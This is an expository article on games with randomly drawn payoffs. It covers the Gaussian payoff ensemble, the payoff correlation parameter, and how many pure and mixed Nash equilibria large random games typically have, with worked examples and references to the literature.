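# Games with random payoffs: what they show about equilibria and learning in large games

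## Games, equilibria and the idea of drawing payoffs at random

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which the result of each player's choice depends on the others' choices. Its basic object is the normal-form game, which has a set of players, a set of actions for each player, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. The players choose at the same time and cannot communicate. Economists use such games to model competition between firms, and biologists use them to model the evolution of competing types.

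A random game is a normal-form game whose payoffs are drawn from a probability distribution. *Finding a Nash equilibrium of a random win-lose game* (2025) begins its short history of the subject with the mathematician A. J. Goldman, who wrote about it in 1957. Physicists began studying random games in the late 1980s, using methods they had developed for disordered magnets. Researchers in both fields want to know how many equilibria large games usually have and whether players who learn from experience ever settle on one.

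### A small game worked through

Two players, Row and Column, have two actions each. In each cell of the table, the first number is Row's payoff and the second is Column's.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 1, 0 | 2, 3 |

A best response is a strategy that gives a player the highest expected payoff against what the others are doing. Row's best response to Left is Top, since 3 exceeds 1, and Row's best response to Right is Bottom. Column's best response to Top is Left, and its best response to Bottom is Right. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which everyone plays a best response, so no player can gain by changing strategy alone. Top-Left and Bottom-Right are both pure Nash equilibria, meaning that each player uses a single action.

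Players may also randomise. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over a player's actions, and its support is the set of actions with positive probability. Suppose Column plays Left and Right with probability 1/2 each. Top and Bottom then both earn Row 1.5 on average, so Row is willing to mix. If Row plays Top with probability 3/5, Left and Right both earn Column 1.2. These two mixtures form a third equilibrium, in which both players do worse than in either pure one. The definition of equilibrium provides no basis for choosing among the three. In *Statistical mechanics of random two-player games*, Berg regards this as a serious drawback of the concept, because most games have many equilibria and a predictive theory would have to pick one.

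The same reasoning works for N actions per player. When Row plays i and Column plays j, Row receives a_ij and Column receives b_ij. Row plays i with probability x_i, and Column plays j with probability y_j, so Row's action i earns Σ_j a_ij y_j on average. In equilibrium, all the actions Row plays with positive probability earn the same average payoff, and no other action earns more. The same is true for Column. John Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one equilibrium if players may mix their actions.

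Some changes to the payoffs leave the best responses and equilibria unchanged. If we double Row's payoffs in the table and then add 7 to them in the Left column only, Top gives Row 13 against Left and 0 against Right, while Bottom gives 9 and 4. Top is still the best response to Left, Bottom is still the best response to Right, and Row is still indifferent when Column mixes half and half. Row gets the extra 7 whenever Column plays Left, whatever Row does, so it doesn't affect Row's choice. By contrast, adding 7 to Row's payoffs in the Top row of the original table would make Top the best response to everything Column might do, and only Top-Left would remain an equilibrium.

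Tewolde (2021), in *Game Transformations That Preserve Nash Equilibria or Best Response Sets*, proved that, for any number of players, only one kind of payoff-by-payoff transformation preserves the equilibria of every game. It multiplies each player's payoffs by a positive constant and adds a constant for each combination of the opponents' actions. Other transformations can still preserve some features of a game. Pangallo, Heinrich and Farmer (2017), in *Best reply structure and equilibrium convergence in generic games*, replaced every best-response payoff with one and every other payoff with zero. In the small table, this keeps both pure equilibria but changes Row's mixture from 3/5 to 1/2.

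### From single games to ensembles

This case-by-case work soon becomes impossible as games grow. A game with p players and N actions each has pN^p payoffs, which is a hundred billion for ten players with ten actions, as Sanders, Galla and Farmer (2016) point out in *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*. Finding mixed equilibria is hard even with two players. One has to guess which actions each player uses (the player's support), solve the linear equations that make those actions equally good, and check that no unused action does better. There are about 4^N pairs of supports to try. Berg used a faster method, but the work still grew roughly as 2.598^N, and he stopped at N = 18. At that rate, going from 18 actions to 50 would multiply the work by about 2 × 10^13.

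A complete list of one large game's equilibria would be little help in understanding another, and modellers seldom know every payoff. Researchers therefore specify an ensemble, which is a probability distribution over games, and look for properties that are typical of its games. A property is typical if the probability that a game drawn from the ensemble has it tends to one as the game grows.

The payoffs are drawn once, before play begins. Galla and Farmer (2011), in *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, stress that the payoffs then stay fixed for as long as the players play. Chance determines only which game the players face, and they can learn about that game.

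Researchers give several reasons for drawing payoffs at random. In *Random replicators with asymmetric couplings*, Galla uses random interactions to represent a lack of knowledge about the real ones. Pangallo, Heinrich and Farmer follow Robert May's work on random ecosystems and treat the ensemble of random games as a null model. If a real game behaves differently from the ensemble, it must have some special property, which researchers can then try to identify. *The value of random zero-sum games* (2026) justifies the approach by analogy with random graphs, which computer scientists already use to study how algorithms perform on typical inputs.

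Results about random games depend on the ensemble, the probability distribution from which the payoffs are drawn. Heinrich, Jang and colleagues (2021), in *Best-response dynamics, playing sequences, and convergence to equilibrium in random games*, describe their results as holding for a share of "all (large) games", which is meaningful only if we specify how to weight the games. Berg and Weigt, in *Entropy and typical properties of Nash equilibria in two-player games*, concede that the choice of distribution can influence the results.

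### The two-player Gaussian ensemble

Most of the physics literature on two-player games uses the ensemble that Berg and Weigt set out. Its one substantial assumption is that different cells of the payoff table are independent and follow the same distribution. Knowing what Row earns at one combination of actions therefore doesn't help predict what Row earns at any other.

The mean and variance of the payoffs can be chosen for convenience without affecting the equilibria. Adding a constant to all of a player's payoffs changes no best response, so the mean can be set to zero. Multiplying them by a positive constant changes none either, so the variance can be set to any positive value. Physicists choose 1/N to keep the sum Σ_j a_ij y_j from growing with N. They rescale each mixed strategy to add up to N instead of one, so that a typical y_j is of order one. The sum then has N terms with variance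 y_j²/N each, and its total variance is the average of the y_j², which stays finite as N grows. If the payoffs had variance one, the sum would grow like √N.

The scale of the payoffs does matter for learning rules. The rule that Galla and Farmer study uses payoffs only after multiplying them by a parameter β, which sets how strongly players favour actions that have done well. Shrinking the payoffs therefore has the same effect as lowering β.

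The payoff correlation Γ describes how the two payoffs in a cell are related, and is defined by setting the average of a_ij b_ij to Γ/N. At Γ = −1, the average of (a_ij + b_ij)² is zero, so one player's gain is always the other's loss and the game is zero-sum. At Γ = 0 the two payoffs are independent, and at Γ = 1 they are identical. Berg and Weigt write κ for the same quantity. Galla and Farmer put each player's own action first in the index, so their b_ji is the b_ij used here.

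To draw a game, take two independent standard normal numbers z_ij and w_ij for each cell and set

a_ij = z_ij / √N, b_ij = (Γ z_ij + √(1 − Γ²) w_ij) / √N.

The chance that both players get a positive payoff in a given cell is then 1/4 + arcsin(Γ)/(2π). It rises from 0 at Γ = −1 to 1/6 at −0.5, 1/4 at 0, 1/3 at 0.5 and 1/2 at Γ = 1.

The numbers below are an example draw with N = 3. They are the first eighteen standard normal values from the older random generator in NumPy, a software library, with seed 0. They omit the common factor 1/√3, which doesn't affect the equilibria.

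| Row's action | z, Column plays 1 | z, Column plays 2 | z, Column plays 3 | w, Column plays 1 | w, Column plays 2 | w, Column plays 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 1.76 | 0.40 | 0.98 | 0.41 | 0.14 | 1.45 |
| **2** | 2.24 | 1.87 | −0.98 | 0.76 | 0.12 | 0.44 |
| **3** | 0.95 | −0.15 | −0.10 | 0.33 | 1.49 | −0.21 |

Only Column's payoffs change with Γ. Row's payoffs are the z values, so Row's best responses to Column's actions 1, 2 and 3 are always 2, 2 and 1.

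| Γ | Column's payoffs | Column's best responses to Row's 1, 2, 3 | Pure equilibria (Row, Column) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −z | 2, 3, 2 | none |
| 0 | w | 3, 1, 2 | (2, 1) and (1, 3) |
| 1 | z | 1, 1, 1 | (2, 1) |

At Γ = −1 Nash's theorem still guarantees an equilibrium, and here it is mixed. Row plays action 1 with probability 0.83 and action 2 otherwise, while Column plays action 2 with probability 0.57 and action 3 otherwise. At Γ = 1 the pure equilibrium is the cell with the largest number in the table, because neither player can get a higher payoff.

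For values of Γ in between, the same eighteen numbers give one pure equilibrium from about −0.91 to −0.10, two from there to 0.80, and one above that. Other draws can give a different pattern. Over many draws of 3-by-3 games, the average number of pure equilibria rises with Γ, from 0.3 at Γ = −1 to 1 at Γ = 0 and 1.8 at Γ = 1, although in this draw the count fell between 0 and 1.

Γ is a property of the ensemble, and estimating it from a single game requires care because games with the same equilibria can have different measured correlations between the players' payoffs. For example, adding a different constant to Row's payoffs in each column of a zero-sum game leaves the equilibria unchanged, by Tewolde's rule, but the correlation is no longer −1 and can be close to zero if the constants are large. Subtracting the column averages from Row's payoffs and the row averages from Column's before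 measuring the correlation removes this ambiguity.

### Why a Gaussian

The usual argument for the normal distribution is that it has the maximum entropy among all distributions with given means, variances and correlations. Entropy here measures how spread out, and so how uninformative, a distribution is. The normal distribution therefore assumes as little as possible beyond those quantities. Pangallo and colleagues and Sanders and colleagues both give this reason, and it still appears in *Complex dynamics in the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick game* (2026).

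The maximum entropy argument is sound, but it only selects a distribution once the constraints are chosen and does not justify the constraints themselves. If a modeller knew that neighbouring actions, such as two nearly equal prices, earn similar payoffs, maximum entropy would give a different ensemble, a Gaussian with correlations between cells.

Berg and Weigt give a second reason: only the first two moments of the payoff distribution matter in the limit of large N, so any distribution with the same two moments would give the same results. *Equilibrium Fluctuations and Exact Ties in Random Matrix Games* (2026) supports this in one setting. It finds that in zero-sum games, the fluctuations of the value and of the number of actions in use have the same large-N limits whether payoffs are Gaussian or are set to +1 or −1 by a fair coin. Small games can still differ, because coin-flip payoffs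 allow exact ties.

The second reason is weaker for pure equilibria. A mixed equilibrium with a large support averages over many payoffs, so the details of their distribution have little effect, but a pure equilibrium depends on the largest entries in a row and a column, where those details matter. Suppose that in each cell the players receive the same Gaussian payoff with probability 1/2 and independent ones otherwise, so the correlation Γ between their payoffs is 1/2. A cell with a shared payoff is an equilibrium if that payoff exceeds 2N − 2 others, which has probability 1/(2N − 1), so the average number of pure equilibria grows like N/4. For the bivariate Gaussian with the same Γ, Berg and Weigt's formula gives growth of only about N^(2/3).

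### More players, and a population that plays itself

In a game with p players, each outcome has p payoffs, and an action's expected payoff is a sum over the N^(p−1) combinations of the opponents' actions. Sanders, Galla and Farmer therefore give each payoff a variance of 1/N^(p−1). They set the correlation between any two players' payoffs at the same outcome to Γ/(p − 1) and make payoffs at different outcomes independent. For a given mean and variance, this is the only Gaussian ensemble that treats all players and all actions alike and has no correlation between outcomes.

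The sum of the p payoffs at one outcome has variance p(1 + Γ)/N^(p−1). Variance cannot be negative, so Γ is at least −1, and at that value the payoffs always sum to zero. The upper limit is Γ = p − 1, where every pair of players has correlation one and all payoffs coincide. In a zero-sum game, the correlation between two players' payoffs is −1 when p = 2, −1/2 when p = 3 and only −1/9 when p = 10, so any two players' interests are much less opposed when there are many players.

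Conventions for scaling payoffs vary, so results need converting before they can be compared. The published version of *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players* (Sanders, Farmer and Galla, 2018) keeps the payoff variance at one and multiplies β by √(N^(p−1)) instead, which is equivalent. One sentence in that paper gives the pairwise correlation as Γ, but the defining formula has Γ/(p − 1).

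Biologists often consider a different case, in which a single population plays against itself. Its members meet in random pairs, and x_i is the share that uses action i. There is only one payoff matrix, so when a member using action i meets one using action j, the first earns a_ij and the second earns a_ji. Γ is now the correlation between a_ij and a_ji. At Γ = −1 the game is again zero-sum, with a_ij = −a_ji.

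Written as a two-player table, such a game looks like a draw from the two-player ensemble, except that cells (i, j) and (j, i) contain the same two payoffs in reverse order. It therefore has N² random numbers instead of 2N². On the diagonal, where both sides choose the same action, they earn the same payoff. Both sides also share a single mixed strategy, whereas Row and Column can use different ones. In *Two-population replicator dynamics and number of Nash equilibria in random matrix games*, Galla studies two separate populations, such as males and females, in which members of one meet only members of the other. This case corresponds to the two-player ensemble.

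Galla's one-population model also allows interactions among more than two individuals, and for these his Γ is the pairwise correlation itself. Γ then cannot equal −1, because three numbers cannot all have opposite signs to one another. The Sherrington-Kirkpatrick game has many players, and in it i and j label the players instead of their actions.

### Average counts and typical counts

The number of equilibria, M, varies from game to game within an ensemble. There are two natural ways to summarise how fast M grows with N. The annealed average, ln⟨M⟩, is the logarithm of the average count, where the brackets denote an average over the ensemble. The quenched average, ⟨ln M⟩, is the average of the logarithm of the count. Dividing either average by N gives an exponential growth rate, and the two rates can differ widely.

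In a hypothetical ensemble, almost every game has e^(0.1N) equilibria, but a fraction e^(−0.2N) of the games have e^(0.5N). At N = 50, a typical game has about 148 equilibria, while about one game in 22,000 has 72 billion. The average over the ensemble is about 3.3 million, though no game has close to that many. Someone who sampled a hundred games would have a more than 99 per cent chance of finding about 148 equilibria in every one.

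As N grows, the frequency of the exceptional games falls at rate 0.2, but the number of equilibria in each grows at rate 0.5. The annealed rate is therefore 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, while the quenched rate tends to 0.1, the rate in a typical game.

The annealed rate is always at least as large as the quenched rate because the logarithm is concave, so the average of log M is at most the logarithm of the average of M (Jensen's inequality). Researchers often calculate the annealed rate anyway, because averaging M is far easier than averaging its logarithm. *Fragile vs robust Multiple Equilibria phases in generalized Lotka-Volterra model* (2026) notes that, for ecological models, mathematicians can also average M rigorously. For the quenched average, Berg had to use the replica trick, which involves averaging M^n for whole numbers n and then extending the formula to n = 0. Physicists rely on this extension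 without a general proof.

The size of the error from the shortcut depends on the system. For two-player games with identical payoffs, Berg and Weigt's annealed rate is 0.362 and Berg's quenched rate is 0.358. The annealed figure therefore overstates the typical number of equilibria by a factor of about 1.2 at N = 50 and about 55 at N = 1,000.

The gap can be far wider. Lacroix-A-Chez-Toine, Le Doussal and Ros (2026), in *Typical number and stability of equilibria in large non-reciprocal complex systems*, compared the two rates for many units that interact through random forces, and found that they agree only when the forces are fully non-reciprocal. For fully reciprocal forces, their formulas give an annealed rate of about 0.097 and a quenched rate of about 0.054. These values assume one standard choice of force statistics and disorder twice as strong as the level at which multiple equilibria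 first appear. With 200 units, the mean number of equilibria would then be several thousand times the typical number.

Some games have no equilibrium of the kind being counted; the zero-sum draw above, for example, has no pure equilibrium. The logarithm of zero is infinite, so Lacroix-A-Chez-Toine and colleagues average ln(M + 1) instead of ln M.

The probability that a random game has at least one equilibrium of a given kind is at most the average number of such equilibria, so if that average tends to zero as games get larger, a typical large game has none. But a typical game may also have none when the average grows without limit, because a few exceptional games can account for nearly all of the equilibria.

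## How many pure equilibria a random game has

Suppose all the payoffs in a random game are independent and come from one continuous distribution, so that ties have probability zero. In a two-player game where each player has N actions, cell (i, j) is a pure equilibrium if Row's payoff a_ij is the largest of the N payoffs Row could get against j, and Column's payoff b_ij is the largest of the N payoffs Column could get against i. Each condition holds with probability 1/N, because any of the N payoffs is equally likely to be the largest. The conditions are independent because they involve different payoffs, so both hold with probability 1/N². There are N² cells, so the average number of pure equilibria is one for every N.

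With p players, an outcome is a pure equilibrium if it satisfies p independent conditions, each with probability 1/N. There are N^p outcomes, so the average number of pure equilibria is again one. The average is still one if players have different numbers of actions, because a player with m actions multiplies the number of outcomes by m and divides each outcome's probability of being an equilibrium by m. Only the ranking of the payoffs matters, so any continuous distribution gives the same answer.

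### The chance that at least one exists

The number of pure equilibria can vary a lot even when its average is one. In a two-by-two game, each player has a best response to each of the opponent's two actions, so there are 16 equally likely patterns of best responses. Two of these patterns have no pure equilibrium, twelve have one, and two have two.

For larger games, the calculation rests on the fact that two pure equilibria can't share a row or a column. If they did, one player would have two best responses to the same action, which requires a tie. Cells that share neither a row nor a column depend on different payoffs and are independent. There are C(N, t)² t! ways to choose t such cells, where C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t things from N, and all t are equilibria with probability 1/N^(2t). The average number of sets of t equilibria is therefore

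S_t = C(N, t)² t! / N^(2t),

which tends to 1/t! as N grows. By the inclusion-exclusion rule, the chance of at least one equilibrium is S_1 − S_2 + S_3 − …, which tends to 1 − 1/2 + 1/6 − … = 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent.

Dresher (1968), in *Probability of a Pure Equilibrium Point in n-Person Games*, credits the two-player formula to Goldberg, Goldman and Newman, and proves that the limit is the same for any number of players. Two equilibria must still differ in the actions of at least two players, but this rules out only a negligible share of pairs of action profiles in a large game. The proof requires the number of actions to grow for only two players. Growth for one player isn't enough. If Row has two actions and Column has very many, Column almost always has different best responses to Row's two actions. Each best response gives an equilibrium with probability 1/2, so the chance of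 at least one equilibrium is 3/4.

Dresher wrote the memorandum for RAND, a research organisation that worked for the US Air Force, and hoped to show that decision-makers could usually do without mixed strategies, which leave the choice to chance. His result doesn't support his conclusion that when players have many actions, "a mixed strategy is rarely an optimal one", because 37 per cent of large games have no pure equilibrium. More actions also make a pure equilibrium less likely, with the chance of at least one falling from 87.5 per cent at N = 2 to 67.2 per cent at N = 10.

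Powers, in *Limiting Distributions of the Number of Pure Strategy Nash Equilibria in n-Person Games* (1990), found the limit of the whole distribution. The number of pure equilibria tends to a Poisson distribution with mean one, in which the probability of k equilibria is e^(−1)/k!. Poisson distributions describe how many of a large number of unlikely and nearly independent events occur. The limit S_t → 1/t! identifies this one, since a Poisson variable with mean one has exactly those averages. William Stanford derived the exact distribution for finite games in 1995, according to the history in Amiet, Collevecchio and colleagues (2019), *Pure Nash Equilibria and Best-Response Dynamics in Random Games*. For two players, the values of S_t give these probabilities:

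| Number of pure equilibria | N = 2 | N = 10 | Large N |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.5% | 32.8% | 36.8% |
| 1 | 75.0% | 41.0% | 36.8% |
| 2 | 12.5% | 20.2% | 18.4% |
| 3 or more | 0% | 5.9% | 8.0% |

The same Poisson limit holds when the number of players grows and the number of actions stays fixed. When each player has two actions, the chance of at least one pure equilibrium is 87.5 per cent for two players and 76.5 per cent for three. Even when a pure equilibrium exists, players may fail to reach it. Wiese and Heinrich (2021), in *The Frequency of Convergent Games under Best-Response Dynamics*, found that the share of games in which successive best responses always lead to a pure equilibrium tends to zero.

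### Zero-sum, identical and symmetric payoffs

The average changes when the two players' payoffs are related. In a zero-sum game, cell (i, j) is an equilibrium if a_ij is the largest entry in its column and the smallest in its row. Among the 2N − 1 entries in that row and column, the N − 1 others in the column must be smaller than a_ij and the N − 1 others in the row must be larger, which happens with probability ((N − 1)!)²/(2N − 1)!. Multiplying by the number of cells, N², gives Goldman's 1957 result, (N!)²/(2N − 1)!. Two pure equilibria of a zero-sum game would have equal payoffs, so without ties there is at most one, and the average is also the probability that one exists. For large N it is close to 2√π N^(3/2)/4^N, so giving each player one more action divides it by nearly four.

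If two players with N actions each always receive identical payoffs, a cell is a pure equilibrium when its payoff is the largest of the 2N − 1 entries in its row and column. The average number of pure equilibria is therefore N²/(2N − 1), or roughly N/2.

In a symmetric game, such as a population playing against itself, b_ij = a_ji. On the diagonal, the two players' conditions are the same, so each of the N diagonal cells is an equilibrium with probability 1/N, and together they contribute one equilibrium on average. Each of the N(N − 1) off-diagonal cells is an equilibrium with probability 1/N², as with independent payoffs, so together they contribute 1 − 1/N on average.

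*Cycle structure of best-response dynamics in random bimatrix games* (Karelas, Lugosi and Zhang, 2026) collects these results and adds one for antisymmetric games, in which b_ij = −a_ji. The table below gives the averages and limits, with the values at N = 10.

| Payoffs | Average number | At N = 10 | Distribution for large N | Chance of at least one, large N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1 | 1 | Poisson, mean 1 | 63% |
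| Antisymmetric | 1 − 1/N | 0.9 | Poisson, mean 1 | 63% |
| Symmetric | 2 − 1/N | 1.9 | Poisson with mean 1, plus twice a Poisson with mean 1/2 | 78% |
| Zero-sum | (N!)²/(2N − 1)! | 0.00011 | zero | 0% |
| Identical | N²/(2N − 1) | 5.26 | normal, mean about N/2, variance about N/8 | 100% |

At N = 10, only about one zero-sum game in 9,240 has a pure equilibrium. In an antisymmetric game, b_ij is the negative of Row's payoff in cell (j, i), so the two players' payoffs in the same cell are independent except on the diagonal. In each diagonal cell, the payoffs sum to zero and no equilibrium is possible, but antisymmetric games still have almost as many pure equilibria as games with independent payoffs.

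In a symmetric game, swapping the players' actions turns one off-diagonal equilibrium into another, so these equilibria come in pairs. The number of pairs tends to a Poisson distribution with mean 1/2. Stanford's paper *The Limit Distribution of Pure Strategy Nash Equilibria in Symmetric Bimatrix Games* (1996) gives the resulting chance of at least one equilibrium, 1 − e^(−1.5), or about 78 per cent. A single Poisson distribution with mean two would give 86 per cent. The chance is lower with pairing because the average number of equilibria is the same but they are concentrated in fewer games.

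When the players have identical payoffs, the number of pure equilibria is much more predictable. At N = 100, the average is 50.3 and the standard deviation is 3.5. Roberts, in *Pure Nash Equilibria of Coordination Matrix Games*, gives an exact formula for the probability of any particular number of equilibria.

The same reasoning applies when Row has m actions and Column has n. The average number of pure equilibria is then m!n!/(m + n − 1)! for zero-sum payoffs and mn/(m + n − 1) for identical payoffs. Roberts points out in *Nash equilibria of Cauchy-random zero-sum and coordination matrix games* that these averages are the same for every continuous payoff distribution, though this does not hold for equilibria in which players mix several actions.

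### Payoffs that are partly correlated

For Γ between −1 and 1, the ranking argument no longer gives the count, which depends on the shape of the payoff distribution. For Gaussian payoffs, Berg and Weigt write the average number of pure equilibria as N² times the probability that each of a cell's two payoffs exceeds N − 1 independent others. They find that this average grows as N^(2Γ/(1+Γ)).

A rough calculation shows where the exponent comes from. Let the payoffs have variance one. The largest of N normal draws is close to u = √(2 ln N), so a cell is an equilibrium roughly when both of its payoffs exceed u. For two standard normal variables with correlation Γ, the probability of this is proportional, up to slowly varying factors, to

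exp(−u²/(1 + Γ)) = N^(−2/(1+Γ)).

Multiplying by the number of cells, N², gives N^(2 − 2/(1+Γ)) = N^(2Γ/(1+Γ)). For p players, when any two players' payoffs have correlation Γ/(p − 1), the same steps give N^(pΓ/(1+Γ)). Heavy-tailed payoffs need a different calculation because their largest values behave differently.

At Γ = −0.5 the exponent is −2, so a game with ten times as many actions has a hundredth as many pure equilibria on average. At Γ = 0 the average does not change with N. At Γ = 0.5 the exponent is 2/3, so a game with ten times as many actions has about 4.6 times as many on average.

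These powers describe only growth and omit the factors in front, which can be large. The table compares them with the values of Berg and Weigt's full integral at N = 10.

| Γ | Power of N | Power at N = 10 | Average number at N = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | N^(−2) | 0.01 | about 0.18 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | N^(2/3) | 4.6 | about 2.6 |

At Γ = −0.5, the power alone is too small by a factor of about 18. A game with ten actions and moderately opposed payoffs still has a reasonable chance of a pure equilibrium, even though a much larger game of this kind almost certainly has none.

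*On the number of pure strategy Nash equilibria in random games* (Rinott and Scarsini, 2000) rigorously analyses how correlation between players' payoffs affects the number of pure equilibria. According to Amiet and colleagues' summary of the results for Gaussian payoffs, this number tends to zero in probability if the correlation is negative, to a Poisson distribution with mean one if it is zero, and to infinity if it is positive. In the positive case, the number also satisfies a central limit theorem, so its fluctuations around the average become normally distributed.

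The average is therefore a good guide to a typical game when Γ is positive. When Γ is negative, nearly every large game has no pure equilibrium and a few have one, so the fluctuations are far larger than the average. Berg and Weigt report that fluctuations become small relative to the average at every Γ except zero, but this can't hold for negative Γ.

### Ties

Ties between payoffs can raise the average number of pure equilibria from one to a number that grows exponentially with the number of players. Amiet and colleagues study games with many players, two actions each and independent payoffs that may tie. If two payoffs tie with probability τ, a player's action is at least as good as the alternative with probability (1 + τ)/2. An outcome is a pure equilibrium when every player's action is at least as good as the alternative. With p players there are 2^p outcomes, so the average number of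 pure equilibria is (1 + τ)^p.

Suppose a fair coin toss sets each payoff to +1 or −1. Then τ = 1/2 and the average number of pure equilibria is 1.5^p. Amiet and colleagues simulated 100 such games for each number of players from 2 to 15, and the average counts followed this curve. For 15 players, the formula gives about 438 equilibria among 32,768 outcomes.

They also proved that the count in a typical game is close to this average. Their central limit theorem gives a standard deviation of about (1 + τ)^(p/2). For the 15-player example this is 21, so about 95 per cent of games should have between 397 and 479 pure equilibria. The limit depends on the payoff distribution only through τ, even if different players have different distributions.

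Most players in these equilibria would lose nothing by changing action. If a player's action is at least as good as the alternative, the two are tied with probability 2τ/(1 + τ), which is 2/3 for coin-flip payoffs. An equilibrium is strict if every player would lose by changing action. The average number of strict equilibria is only (1 − τ)^p, or about 0.00003 for 15 players with coin-flip payoffs. Ties therefore create many weak equilibria but leave almost no strict ones.

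Near-ties have a similar effect if players ignore small gains. Suppose payoffs are standard normal and no player switches for a gain of 0.1 or less. Two payoffs differ by at most 0.1 with probability 0.056, so with p players the average number of outcomes from which nobody switches is about 1.056^p. For 100 players this is roughly 240, compared with an average of one exact pure equilibrium. The chance that at least one such outcome exists tends to one as the number of players grows, so the result that 37 per cent of games have no pure equilibrium depends on players responding to arbitrarily small gains.

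When the number of actions grows instead, the effect depends on how common ties are at the top of the payoff range. *On the number of pure Nash equilibria in random n person games* considers payoffs drawn from a finite set of values. The number of pure equilibria still has a Poisson limit, but its mean depends on how fast the set of values grows. For example, if two players each have N actions and there are N equally likely payoff values, the mean tends to about 2.5 as N grows.

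In zero-sum games, ties can make the average number of pure equilibria misleading. With N = 10 and coin-flip payoffs, the average is 0.195, about 1,800 times the figure without ties, but only about 2 per cent of these games have any pure equilibria. If Row wins in every cell of a row, all ten cells are equilibria. The same is true of a column in which Row always loses.

### What players earn at a pure equilibrium

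A pure equilibrium gives each player the best payoff available against the others' actions, but another outcome may be better for everyone. In a two-player game with N actions per player and independent standard normal payoffs, each player's payoff at an equilibrium is the largest of N draws, which averages 1.54 when N = 10. In the cell that is best for the pair, the mean of their two payoffs averages about 1.77. When N = 100, the figures are 2.51 and 2.72. Both grow like √(2 ln N), so their ratio slowly approaches 1.

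Berg and Weigt find that typical payoffs at pure equilibria are, to leading order, the same for every Γ above −1. But the highest average payoff the two players can get in any cell grows like √(2(1 + Γ) ln N), because positive correlation makes it easier to find a cell that is good for both. At Γ = 0.5 it exceeds the typical equilibrium payoff by about 22 per cent in the limit. At negative Γ it falls below √(2 ln N), the level both players would need in an equilibrium, which also shows why pure equilibria disappear.

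A weaker test of efficiency is that no other outcome would make both players better off. In a large game with independent payoffs, the number of outcomes that both players would prefer to a given pure equilibrium is approximately Poisson with mean ST, where S and T are independent exponential variables with mean one that measure how exceptional the two equilibrium payoffs are. The probability that there are none is the average of e^(−ST), which is 0.596, so in about 40 per cent of pure equilibria both players would gain by moving together to another cell.

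Quattropani and Scarsini (2020), in *Efficiency of Equilibria in Games with Random Payoffs*, prove that when there are many players with two actions each and ties are impossible, any pure equilibria have nearly the same average payoff per player. In a pure equilibrium, each player receives the better of two independent draws, so for standard normal payoffs the average tends to 1/√π, or about 0.56, as the number of players grows.

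A game with p players and two actions each has 2^p outcomes. For normal payoffs, the players' average payoff in a given outcome exceeds x with probability roughly e^(−px²/2). Some outcome is therefore likely to reach x as long as 2^p e^(−px²/2) is not small, which holds up to x = √(2 ln 2), or about 1.18. Players at a pure equilibrium receive, on average, less than half of what the best outcome would give them. Joel Cohen asked in 1998 how often the equilibria of a random game, pure or mixed, maximise the sum of the payoffs. For pure equilibria in these games, the probability tends to zero as the number of players grows.

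Even so, the players would almost never all agree to leave such an equilibrium. Each player's equilibrium payoff is the better of two draws, and a payoff elsewhere beats it with probability 1/3. The average number of outcomes that all p players prefer is therefore less than (2/3)^p, which is 0.017 for ten players. Moving to the outcome with the highest total payoff would raise the average payoff but leave some players worse off.

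If ties are possible, the exponentially many equilibria can differ widely in average payoff. Quattropani and Scarsini show that almost all of them have the same average payoff in the limit, while the best and worst tend to other fixed values. If a fair coin sets each payoff to 0 or 1, their formulas give 2/3 for almost all equilibria, 1 for the best and about 0.23 for the worst. The best equilibrium is then as good as any outcome of the game, but a player who knows only that the game is in equilibrium can't assume it is the best one.

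Changing the distribution of payoffs can change how efficient the equilibria are without changing how many there are. Suppose each player in the many-player normal game receives a bonus of 10 whenever the next player uses action 1. Nobody can affect their own bonus, so the equilibria stay the same. About half the players use action 1 at a typical equilibrium, so the average payoff there rises from 0.56 to about 5.6. If everyone used action 1, the average would be about 10. The gap between the equilibria and the best outcome therefore grows from about 0.6 to more than 4.

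## How many mixed equilibria there are and what they look like

In random two-player games with independent payoffs, the average number of pure equilibria stays at one as N grows, but the average number of mixed equilibria grows exponentially, reaching about 300 billion at N = 100.

Almost every game has a finite and odd number of equilibria, as Vujic (2023) notes. The exceptions have probability zero when payoffs come from a continuous distribution. *A bound on the proportion of pure strategy equilibria in generic games* (1993) proves that, outside these exceptions, a game with 2m + 1 equilibria has at least m mixed ones. A game with ten pure equilibria therefore has at least nine mixed ones. Most large games have far more mixed equilibria than this bound requires.

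### Counting one pair of supports at a time

One way to count equilibria is to find the probability that each possible pair of supports produces one. Without ties, the two supports must be the same size. If Row uses k actions, making them equally good puts k − 1 conditions on Column's weights, and Column can meet these only by using at least k actions. The same argument with the players swapped shows that Row must use at least as many actions as Column.

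There are C(N, k)² ways to choose k actions for each player. For each choice, the equal-payoff conditions are linear equations with one solution. That solution is an equilibrium if it passes two tests.

The first test is that all the weights are positive. Column's weights must make Row's k actions equally good. If all of Row's payoffs against one of Column's actions change sign, the weight on that action changes sign too. With Gaussian payoffs the altered game is as likely as the original, so all 2^k patterns of signs are equally likely before the weights are scaled to add up to one. Only the all-positive and all-negative patterns give valid probabilities, so Column's weights are valid with probability 2/2^k. Row's weights depend on Column's payoffs and are independently valid with the same probability. Both sets are therefore valid with probability 1/4^(k−1).

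The second test is that no unused action does better. Let payoffs have variance one, let v be Row's payoff in the candidate equilibrium, and let |y| be the square root of the sum of Column's squared weights. An unused action of Row's earns a normally distributed payoff with standard deviation |y|, so it earns at most v with probability Φ(t), where t = v/|y| and Φ(t) is the chance that a standard normal variable is at most t. Column's weights depend only on the differences between the payoffs to Row's used actions, while v also depends on their averages. For Gaussian payoffs, these differences and averages are independent, so t is normal with mean zero and variance 1/k.

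The average number of equilibria with supports of size k is therefore

E_k = C(N, k)² × 4^(−(k−1)) × [∫ Φ(t)^(N−k) g_k(t) dt]²,

where g_k is the normal density with mean zero and variance 1/k. Roberts gives this formula with a constant that is too large by a factor of two, as the case k = 1 shows.

For k = N = 2 the formula gives 1/4. This agrees with the 16 patterns of best responses in a two-by-two game, since a mixed equilibrium exists in the two patterns with no pure equilibrium and the two patterns with two. At N = 10 the formula gives about nine equilibria on average:

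| Support size k | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
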